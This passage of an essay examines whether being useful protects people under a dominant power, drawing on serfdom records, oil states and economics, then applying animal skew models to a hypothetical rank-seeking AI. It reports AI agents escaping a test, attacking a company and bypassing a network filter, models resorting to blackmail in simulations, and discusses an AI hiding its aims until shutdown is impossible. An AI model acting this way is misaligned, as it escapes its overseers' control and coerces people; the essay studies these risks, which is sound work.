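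A shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, which encourages coercion, but it also raises wages outside the coercive sector, which discourages it. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second effect was larger in western Europe after the Black Death. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and its population fell while western Europeans were buying more of its grain, so the first effect could have been larger there.

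In Bowles and Hammerstein's employment model, animals that could hide their effort did better, and the older martin left the yearling more than the yearling could get elsewhere. A coerced worker can also hide her effort, but she gets no such surplus because the employer can punish failure and make leaving worse for her. The model also gives workers a reason to become less useful to their present employer. They gain from skills that would help them elsewhere and lose from skills that matter only to him, so they might even sabotage his equipment.

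In the model, each employer already has a worker and does not compete with other employers for her. This describes serfs and captives well, but it leaves out the competition for workers that worried Russian soldiers. The model also leaves out how employers get the state to help them.

### Plague and labour duties in Estonia

Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, tested whether scarce labour increased coercion in Estonia, where German-speaking landlords ruled over Estonian serfs. Written contracts recorded how many days of work each household owed. The plague of 1710–12 killed an estimated 57% of the population, with losses ranging from nobody on some manors to every serf on others. Raster found almost nothing that predicted which manors within a county would lose the most people, so the plague came close to a random experiment.

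By 1732 the average manor demanded 27 days of work a week for each *Haken*, a measure of land equal to about 6 hectares. A household with half a *Haken* therefore owed nearly 14 days a week, more than one person could work, and some households hired landless serfs to do part of it.

Landlords whose workers had become scarcer demanded more labour. An increase of one standard deviation in scarcity was associated with about 2.2 extra days of labour per *Haken* each week, or 8% of the average. When Raster used recorded deaths to isolate the part of the shortage that the plague caused, the figure rose to about 5.3 days, or 20%. The second estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 0.3 to 10 days), but both are positive. Two earlier plagues had much smaller effects.

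Raster also reports that the effect was stronger where serfs had fewer outside options. Landlords controlled access to towns and helped one another recover runaways. Serfs had even fewer places to go when one family owned several neighbouring manors.

Klein and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing 11,336 Bohemian villages. Serfs in villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. They describe the effect as neither huge nor trivial, and it was much larger when they counted work by draught animals. In an earlier version, *Was Domar Right?* (2017), Klein and Ogilvie used Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model to interpret the result and concluded that the effect Domar described outweighed that of outside options. The 2021 version drops that framework because too few records survive to measure the two effects separately across countries.

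These tests support Domar's argument where landlords could stop people from leaving. The claim that labor scarcity freed workers elsewhere rests mainly on evidence from western Europe, which differed from eastern Europe in many ways besides its towns.

### What serfs could withhold

Even serfs who could not leave had some influence over how landlords used them. Bohemian landlords gave unpaid serfs simple tasks that were easy to supervise. They had to pay for work that needed care or skill, because serfs who were forced to do it could easily do it badly. The workers they hired were often local serfs too.

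Villages could also defend old privileges. About 16% of the Bohemian villages owed no forced labour in 1757, usually because their founding terms, often centuries old, had not required any. Villagers resisted new duties more effectively than increases in old ones, using lawsuits, appeals and revolts. Open rebellion was less successful, and landlords put down a general uprising in 1680 with the state's help.

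The Bohemian crown and the landlords both needed the serfs, and they mostly cooperated with each other. The crown depended on serfs for taxes and soldiers, so it had its own reason to limit what landlords took from them. But it also relied on the landlords to collect the taxes and choose the recruits. It gave the serfs weak protection and sent troops against them when they revolted.

When serfdom ended in Estonia in 1816–19, former serfs could move within the country if they registered with the police. On average, those who moved went to manors that demanded 2.28 fewer days of work per *Haken* each week. But the right to leave did little for people without land of their own. Landlords evicted many peasants, few Estonians could afford land, and living standards generally fell in the following decades. Forced labour on rented land remained legal until 1849 in the south and 1856 in the north.

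### Rulers with oil

Landlords needed peasants because land produced little without them. A government that lives on oil revenue needs fairly few workers to produce the oil, may hire many of them from abroad, and can manage with low taxes. If dependence on the population restrains rulers, such governments should be more autocratic.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduced demands for a say in government. They could also pay for larger security forces. And fewer of their people moved into the industrial and service jobs that have often helped citizens to organise.

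In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil-rich countries might have been autocratic for other reasons. A weak state that had failed to develop other industries, for example, might depend on oil and be badly governed without the oil causing the bad government. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic.

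Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that a change in the 1970s was hard to see in these long records. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then took control of the industry, and Andersen and Ross argued that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely after that. The narrower claim that oil has helped existing autocracies survive since the 1970s has held up better than the claim that oil turns democracies into autocracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

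Oil states are a poor test of what happens to people whom a ruler does not need. Their governments still need soldiers and officials, and many give citizens cheap fuel, public jobs or free services. Oil money also helps a ruler defeat revolts, so it is hard to separate the effects of his reduced need for taxes from the effects of citizens' reduced power to resist.

These records suggest that being useful isn't enough to protect people. After the plague, Estonian landlords needed each serf more and demanded more work from him. Usefulness helped people who could also go elsewhere, do the work badly or resist. English peasants, for example, could take vacant farms, and Bohemian landlords had to pay for careful work. The oil evidence, as far as it goes, suggests that people who have none of these powers are no safer when a ruler stops needing them.

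## Whether usefulness would protect people from a dominance-driven AI

If a far stronger artificial agent wanted high rank over others for its own sake, people facing it could be like the Estonian serfs, needed but not protected. Such an agent may never exist, but we can use the skew models to work out how much people would benefit from being needed by it.

### Putting people into the models

Relatedness is zero because people share no genes with a machine. Unlike a dominant bird whose helper is her sister, the agent would lose nothing when people did badly. People's chance of winning a fight is close to zero, because the agent is assumed to be far stronger.

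People's outside option is what they could have beyond the agent's reach. People fed themselves long before computers existed, so this option would be poor only if the agent controlled the land and energy they needed, or could bring back anyone who left, as landlords did with runaway serfs. An agent that wanted rank over people would have a particular reason to keep them from leaving, because those who left would no longer rank below it.

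Usefulness is whatever the agent gets from people that it could not get without them. Suppose the agent could produce 900 units of resources a year alone and 1,000 with people's help, where resources stand in for the offspring in the animal models. People who escaped could produce 5 units beyond what they needed to live. People who fought would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning and being able to produce 100, or 0.1 on average. A dominant in full control has to leave them only the larger amount, 5. If people became so useful that joint output rose to 2,000, they would still get 5. If the agent made escape impossible, they would get 0.1.

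Usefulness affects whether the agent gains by keeping people alive. If feeding everyone takes 20 units and their work adds 100, the agent gains. But the same comparison applies to each person separately. Suppose a tenth of the population did nine-tenths of the useful work. Feeding that tenth would take 2 units and bring in 90, while feeding everyone else would take 18 and bring in only 10, so the agent would do better without those other people.

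An agent that wanted rank for its own sake would have another use for people, because it would need somebody to outrank. If it cared about ranking above people in particular, no machine could take their place. That need might keep some people alive after their work had become worthless, but a small or captive population would meet it as well as a large and free one.

### Work that the agent cannot check

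Subordinates do better in the employment model, in which the dominant cannot see or compel their effort. Bowles and Hammerstein expect their model to apply to any species in which subordinates help in ways that the dominant cannot directly control. The model might apply to people if the agent wanted something from them that it could not easily verify, such as an honest opinion.

The table uses the simplified numbers from the martin example. A worker who makes an effort *f* produces *f*, runs a risk worth *f*²/2, and has an outside option of zero.

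| What the agent can do | Worker's share of the product | Effort | Agent's gain | Worker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot check the work | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Checks the work and sets the effort | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Also punishes refusal, with a harm of 0.3 | 20% | 1 | 0.80 | −0.3 |

In the second row, the worker's half of the product only makes up for the risk. In the third row, the worker accepts terms that are worse than never having met the agent, because refusing would be just as bad. The worker is in the position of a captive because the work is valuable to the agent.

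If the agent could check the work and set the effort, its gain would double from 0.25 to 0.50, so it would have good reason to invest in surveillance. Human employers already do something similar. Bowles and Hammerstein mention "guard labour", people whose job is to prevent theft or keep other workers up to speed. An agent much more capable than people would probably check their work better than any human employer does.

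Suppose the agent could also buy a machine that does the whole job and produces 1. The agent would replace the unsupervised worker once the machine cost less than 0.75, the supervised worker once it cost less than 0.50, and the captive once it cost less than 0.20. The worst-treated workers would keep their jobs longest because they cost the agent least.

### The comparison with bees

Honeybees are a hopeful precedent. People could do them enormous harm, but keep them because they pollinate crops and make honey. The growth of human power since 10,000 BC has not wiped them out. An AI with goals of its own might similarly keep people for skills that it would find hard to reproduce. The AI could also talk to people, which would make cooperation easier than it is between people and ants.

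The argument does not depend on people being useful. Most species that could harm one another avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, or ignore each other, as people and plankton do. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so we can't predict from its ability alone which it would choose.

That is a fair point about AI in general, but it is less reassuring about an agent that wants rank. Such an agent could not get rank by avoiding or ignoring people, the outcomes that would leave people the most freedom. A more capable agent could also replace people more easily. Farmers still rent beehives because nobody has built a cheaper pollinator, but most stopped keeping working horses once they could buy tractors.

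Being kept does not guarantee a good life. A house cat has an easier life than a wild one mainly because people are fond of it, and the models do not include fondness. Chickens are much more useful than cats and live much worse lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) similarly compares people in an economy run by AI to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

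### Comparative advantage

Economists have a more precise reason to expect people to remain useful. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose there are only two kinds of work, making designs and doing repairs.

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
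| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both designing and repairing, but it could make 5 designs in the time it takes to do one repair. If it gives a person 3 designs to do the repair instead, it ends up 2 designs ahead. A person who does 2 repairs an hour gets 6 designs, instead of the 1 they could have made in that time.

Any rate between 0.5 and 5 designs per repair benefits both sides, so the person could earn anything from 1 to 10 designs an hour. The principle does not determine where in that range the wage falls. If many owners of machines competed for workers, the wage would rise towards 10. As in the concession model, a single agent with no competitors could offer barely more than the person's outside option, which here is the 1 design an hour they could make alone.

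In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) analysed the competitive case. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Machines then do at least some of every kind of work that growth depends on, and workers earn the value of the computing power their work saves. In the example, two repairs save a tenth of an hour of machine time, enough for 10 designs, so the worker gets the top of the range.

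But the wage then stops rising. If machines became ten times faster at both jobs, two repairs would save a hundredth of an hour, which would still be worth 10 designs. The worker would earn the same while the economy grew, so labour's share of income would approach zero. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but in his model "we would not be missed".

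He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before such AI existed. To prove it, he imagines moving a small group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. An efficient economy would not gain by moving them, so they must already be earning at least that much outside the zone. The argument relies on workers having this outside option, and Restrepo acknowledges that it holds only if the zone needs nothing that the AI economy also wants. It also requires somebody to allow the zone to exist, which an agent that wanted rank over everyone would have no reason to do.

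### Land, energy and wages too low to live on

People need land to grow food, and an AI economy may want the same land for data centres and solar panels. In the example, a person who works 2,000 hours a year at the highest possible wage earns 20,000 designs. If the plot that feeds this person could instead power one machine all year, the machine would make 876,000 designs. Even if half of those went on hardware, the machine's owner could bid more than twenty times as much for the land as the person could. If machines became ten times faster, the owner could bid ten times as much, but the person would earn no more.

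Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this argument with a standard model of the economy, in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task, so adding it to the economy is like adding a huge number of workers. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1. If the supply of labour grows a thousandfold and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6% of their old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by half, because the amount of land stays the same. Technology would then have to double the output from the same inputs to bring wages back to their old level.

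Barnett thinks technology might well keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, the shortage of land and energy will push wages down. In the past there was a floor, because when wages fell below subsistence, some workers died and labor became scarcer. Machines that can do the same work would remove that floor, since a machine may need less energy than a person. Barnett guesses a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance by 2125. These are personal judgements, not results of the model.

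The prediction is about wages, not how well people live. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post on a company website, argues that full automation would probably leave most people much better off, because they also earn money from investments and governments could give them more. This is a reasonable reply if people's property is secure. But shares and pensions are claims that somebody has to honour, and Barnett's earlier article accepts that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. A dominant agent with nothing to fear from its subordinates would have little reason to honour those claims, so investment income would protect people from low wages but not from the agent.

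Competition between several powerful agents would not necessarily help either. In the bidding game, competition between dominants raises a helper's share only because the helper adds something. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes two AI-run states in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's comfort, and the other spends less on them and more on growth. If the states started at the same size and the first grew by 8% a year because of that spending while the second grew by 10%, the second would be two and a half times as large after 50 years and might take over the first. So competition works against people once supporting them takes more than they contribute, though it favours them before then.

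### Jobs that might stay with people

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, doubt that computers could replace every kind of worker. Fans watch athletes because the athletes are human, for example, so a faster machine would not be a substitute. This kind of demand could last, but it depends on the tastes of whoever is paying. If an agent came to control most of the resources, demand would depend on its tastes rather than the fans'.

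*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) answers Restrepo more directly, claiming that "humans will indeed be missed" because the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what machines have done. As automation spreads, people would move into setting goals, checking results and taking legal responsibility for them. This may be a good description of an economy that exists to satisfy people, because somebody has to check whether the machines did what people wanted, and people are the best judges of that. An agent pursuing its own rank would not need to know whether its work met human wishes, and legal responsibility matters only where courts can enforce it. The job of verifier therefore protects people only as long as they are in charge.

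Thompson and colleagues also criticise Restrepo's conclusion that workers would benefit. Restrepo assumes that workers earn what they add to output, but Thompson and colleagues argue that the owners of AI companies might become rich enough to have overwhelming political power and change how income is distributed. The objection is stronger for an agent that holds the power itself, since the market wage of 10 designs in the example is available only if something stops the stronger side from setting the terms.

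### Needed for now

AI systems currently need people. They run on chips from factories that people built and operate, and on electricity from power stations and grids that people maintain. An agent that lost these workers' help would soon stop running, however clever it was. To manage without people, it would need robots that could do the mining, building and repair work.

In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations grows faster than it would have. Even very rapid change would therefore leave a lot of work for people, at least until 2030. But these figures are model results from a company that sells AI, and they don't measure how much AI companies depend on people.

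People could be needed for a long time. Thompson and colleagues point out that annual improvements in the performance of ordinary processors per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, though the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. They also cite a 2024 analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, which estimated that employing people for some of this work would remain cheaper for decades even if the price of automating it halved every year. That estimate covers only one kind of work, and being cheaper does not make people indispensable.

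In Restrepo's model, such a period could end abruptly. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and wages adjust smoothly. But if computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is finding out how to automate a task, workers whose last task resists automation can earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as somebody automates it. Those workers could not predict their later pay from their high pay just before then.

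If a dominance-driven AI treated people well while it still needed them, that would be weak evidence of how it would treat them later. A dominant female meerkat may let females she has evicted return when there are pups to feed, but she usually evicts them again at her next pregnancy. A patient AI might likewise treat people well until it had robots to maintain its power supply. By helping to build those robots, people would shorten the time it needed them.

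Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose their influence in this way even if no AI wanted to dominate them. They argue that institutions have stayed roughly in line with what people want because those institutions depended on people, and that AI could end that dependence. Governments have relied on citizens for work, taxes and military service, and companies have relied on them as workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. The records from Estonia and Bohemia suggest, more narrowly, that dependence helps people who can withhold what others need, such as by striking or refusing to pay taxes. If AI did the work and paid the taxes, strikes and refusals to pay tax would lose their force.

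Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so conflict over AI could begin long before machines could replace everyone. This matters for the skew models because people would have a much better chance of winning a contest while an agent still depended on them.

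People might resist in time, as the objection suggests, but they might not succeed. Expecting automation can also weaken their position. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once a task looks likely to be automated, companies and workers have less reason to invest in the skills it requires. People could then become easier to replace before any machine was ready to replace them.

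## What does not carry over from animal groups to people and AI

The argument about usefulness assumed an AI that wants rank over people, but an AI might not want it. The argument also predicted how that AI would treat us using formulas made for wasps and mongooses, and those formulas leave out several things that would matter a great deal to people.

### Whether an AI would want to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people link intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but does not set them. Orangutans, among the most intelligent animals, live largely alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun see no reason why AI would want to take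 over, since it did not go through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct.

They are probably right that intelligence alone would not produce a drive to dominate. But an AI could be dangerous without one. An AI that cared only about finishing a large project would do better with more resources and nobody able to switch it off, so it might fight people for control without caring about rank. LeCun has also compared future AI to staff who are cleverer than their boss and don't want the boss's job. This comparison assumes engineers know how to build an AI with that temperament. Staff also work for people who can fire them, and some dictators started out as trusted subordinates.

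An AI might also pick up coercive habits from human writing. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that language models absorb the whole range of human dealings from their training text, including ultimatums, unequal treaties and blackmail. Most of that text describes ordinary cooperation, so models usually cooperate. Later training on human ratings strengthens this tendency without erasing the coercive patterns. They expect those patterns to surface when power is very unequal, and they point to simulations in which many leading models resorted to blackmail. This reasonably answers the claim that only evolution could make a machine coercive. It is weaker evidence for a drive to dominate, because a model can learn how coercion works without acquiring a drive for rank.

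The drive could also come from the people who design the AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers a hypothetical AI that works like the human brain and learns from a reward function, the part of its code that scores how well things are going. Programmers can write any reward function they like, and Byrnes thinks this choice is their best chance to shape the AI's motives. He would start with the human drives to enjoy a friend's happiness and a friend's good opinion. He would leave out the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights, and he doesn't want an AI that seeks status.

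Status-seeking may be hard to leave out, though, because in Byrnes's account it grows from the same wish for approval that helps make people honest and considerate. A far more capable AI that wanted admiration could get more of it by brainwashing people than by deserving it. An attempt to copy human decency could therefore produce something close to a dominance-driven agent. Some of his critics also think that fewer human drives are innate than he supposes and most emerge through learning. If so, leaving status-seeking out of the code would not guarantee that an AI never learned it.

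*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether AI needs a human model at all, arguing that an AI's motives only have to add up to safe behaviour in situations where it could do serious harm. Designers who took this approach would have no reason to copy the human wish for approval. But they could not use human experience to guess what might go wrong, and Byrnes gives that ability as one reason for copying people. The paper also concedes that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful way to pursue them that its principles do not rule out.

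### What the formulas leave out

Skew models measure success in offspring, and rank matters in them only as a way to have more. An agent that valued rank for its own sake might be easier to live under if deference satisfied it, because people could defer and keep most of what they had. Female long-tailed macaques, for example, have strict ranks but differ only modestly in how many young they have. But rank is relative, so one party can rise only if another falls, whereas two wasps can both gain by rearing more young together. An agent that wanted obedience would also take the freedom that people most want to keep, even if it provided for them well.

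In the models, selection also sets the shares over many generations. Nonacs and Hager found that animals seldom adjust shares to their current circumstances, perhaps because they follow rules that work well on average. Such a rule can protect a subordinate. If the number of young an unrelated subordinate could expect from breeding alone fell from 0.6 to 0.1, a dominant following an inherited rule might go on leaving her 0.6 for generations. A dominant that calculated would cut this to 0.1 immediately, so the concession model could fit a calculating AI better than it fits wasps. But people and an agent meeting for the first time would have no outcome already settled by selection, and either could misjudge the other and start a fight that harmed both.

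Dominant animals age and die, so a subordinate can gain by waiting. A subordinate wasp with a 30% chance of inheriting a nest that would rear 1 young can expect 0.3 young on average from waiting. People have also outlived their despots. Software doesn't age, and an AI agent could copy itself, so people would gain nothing by waiting for a dominant one to die. For now, companies regularly replace their AI models with new ones, but this limits an agent's reign only as long as people control the replacement.

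Animals in a group belong to one species and are often relatives, whereas any concern a machine had for people would have to come from its design. Byrnes thinks human sympathy depends partly on inborn responses to faces, voices and movement, and that an AI would need some substitute for them to care about people in particular.

A little concern for people might do nothing or quite a lot, depending on how the agent values resources. Suppose it has 1,000 units to divide and people could get 5 by leaving. If each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last, and it cares even slightly less about people's units than its own, it will leave them only 5. If it instead values each doubling of its own resources equally, and each doubling of people's resources a hundredth as much, it will leave them about 10. This is the most hopeful of the differences, but it depends on designers successfully giving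 the agent that concern.

Under complete skew, a subordinate animal has no young but can survive, whereas a person with no share of the resources would starve. The formulas also have no term for replacing a helper with a machine. The closest term is what the dominant can produce alone. In the earlier example, the agent could produce 900 units alone and 1,000 with people's help. If new machines raised the first figure to 996, the two sides would produce more apart (996 + 5 = 1,001) than together (1,000). An animal group would then break up, and the subordinate would live on whatever it could produce elsewhere. The models do not cover a dominant that also wants the subordinate's 5 units.

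Competition between several AI agents would help people only while people's work was worth more than their upkeep, and only if the agents did not agree to divide people up among themselves.

### People hold the power first

People build the AI, and this is the difference that most favours them. At first they can change it, limit what it controls or shut it down. In skew terms, it begins as a subordinate that people can evict.

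OpenAI used its power to pause AI training in 2026. In July, its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

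These pauses show that a developer can still stop its systems and will sometimes accept a delay to do so. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had escaped their limits, and it decided for itself when to stop and restart. An agent that hid its aims until people could no longer shut it down would give them no such warning. It would hold back only while people could still stop it, as the subordinate in the restraint model holds back only while the dominant can evict it.

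### Whether honesty needs the risk of getting caught

Byrnes examines this problem in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, two sides of his own thinking. The pessimist argues that people follow norms partly because somebody might catch them breaking one. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out, which is conceivable even if unlikely, and feels ashamed. A far more capable AI could devise lies that nobody could detect, and then nothing would restrain it. On this view, the wish for approval produces cooperation only among those of roughly equal power.

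The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues. Some care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character. They cannot brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them, so this motive gives them no reason to manipulate anyone. The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with people who can approve or object, since people often go wrong in isolation or with unchecked power. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, the former leader of Singapore, who had great power for 30 years and stayed fairly humble. The optimist adds that designers might be able to remove an AI's need for such contact.

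Byrnes then examines his own honesty. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he will contradict someone in public knowing they will think less of him. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest and correct. He also warns against confusing a fear of getting caught with kindness, because a ruthless AI with that fear would wait until it had a better plan.

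He tentatively answers that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. An AI that learned its virtues by seeking people's approval would probably learn to seem honest, because that is easier than being honest and pleases people just as well. He has more hope for pride that grows out of something the AI already enjoys. For example, an AI that disliked confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in doing the same. He is unsure how this works in people and admits that the plan sounds convoluted.

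The argument rests mostly on introspection and a few examples. Lee is a weak example because, as the optimist concedes, he never had absolute power. The pessimist's claim that good treatment depends on the other side's ability to object is more testable.

### Language models dividing money

Two economic games test something like this claim on a small scale. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the other player cannot refuse. Someone who shares only to avoid a refusal will give less in the dictator game. People typically offer about 40% in the ultimatum game and give about 28% in the dictator game.

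In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten language models on the dictator game, where the partner cannot refuse an offer, and the ultimatum game, where the partner can. They used sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, told the models that they already had some money or that they had none, and repeated each condition 150 times. Five of the ten models offered more when the partner could refuse, except that one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the opposite at the highest stake. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the pessimist's prediction. It gave a powerless partner almost nothing, and in the ultimatum game its written reasoning worked out how little it could offer without being refused. The other five models gave more to the partner who could not refuse.

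Polachek and colleagues read this as a failure to understand the ultimatum game, which is plausible, so the players' generosity towards a powerless partner may reflect confusion as much as principle.

More reasoning tends to make language models less generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer directly with related models, or other settings of the same model, that reason at length first. Each played the dictator game 100 times.

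| Developer | Share given when answering directly | Share given after extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without "Thinking") | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 41.0% | 32.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' experiment but more than a quarter here. The instructions differed, and small differences in wording can have large effects. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025), most of the eight models usually split the money evenly, but Google's Gemini was far more generous when the researchers wrote the currency as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

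Anyone who controls a model can also adjust its generosity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one word in the instructions to a small model from Meta, so that the instructions described a selfish decision-maker instead of a generous one. The share the model gave fell from 49.1% to 22.1%. They then found internal features of the model linked to this difference. In a separate game about trusting a partner with money, altering these features in one direction raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and altering them in the other lowered it to 2.8%. Designers can use this method to make a model kinder, but people with other aims could use it too.

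AI models also respond inconsistently to a partner's power. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that average ultimatum offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a small Llama model. A larger Llama offered about 92% of a $10 sum when playing for itself against another AI, but advised people to offer about 20%. In another version of the paper, they report that the very generous offers reflected the risk of a refusal, although an even split would usually be enough to avoid one. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiating a price did not adjust to whether they had good alternatives. Weak sellers still opened with extreme demands, and models often conceded more when they were in the stronger position. The concession model assumes a dominant that calculates how much to concede, so current AI models are poor examples of one.

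Veto power protected the weaker side when three copies of a language model bargained for rival groups in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). In games where the groups' interests conflicted, majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 left one group worse off than no deal. When every group had a veto, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. In a later experiment with another model, the group facing a loss vetoed all 83 offers that would have harmed it. In all 60 games, that group asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but such a plan passed in only 6 because the proposer usually offered something else. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The veto kept the weaker group from losing, as an outside option does, but did not ensure it a share of the possible gains.

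Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power over a shared pool. Four copies of a model could each take from the pool in each of 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled, up to the starting amount, but the pool collapsed if they left too little. In one version, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others took, but had the same limit on how much it could take. In another, a "king" could take everything that remained. The table gives the average number of rounds the pool lasted over five runs.

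| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

Most kings also ruined the pool they depended on. Each unit an agent took earned it a third of a point, while each unit left in the pool earned every agent a quarter of a point and could double for the next round. A self-interested king with any foresight would have kept the pool going. The agents were all copies of the same model, but that did not make them look after one another, though each was playing for its own payoff.

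GPT-4o's king seems to be the exception, since its pool always lasted. But in the run Borah shows in detail, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one, when it had no future income to protect. One of o3's surviving runs followed the same pattern. A selfish but patient agent would behave this way, though a few runs of a game with a known ending are weak evidence about motives. None of these models had real power over anyone, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.
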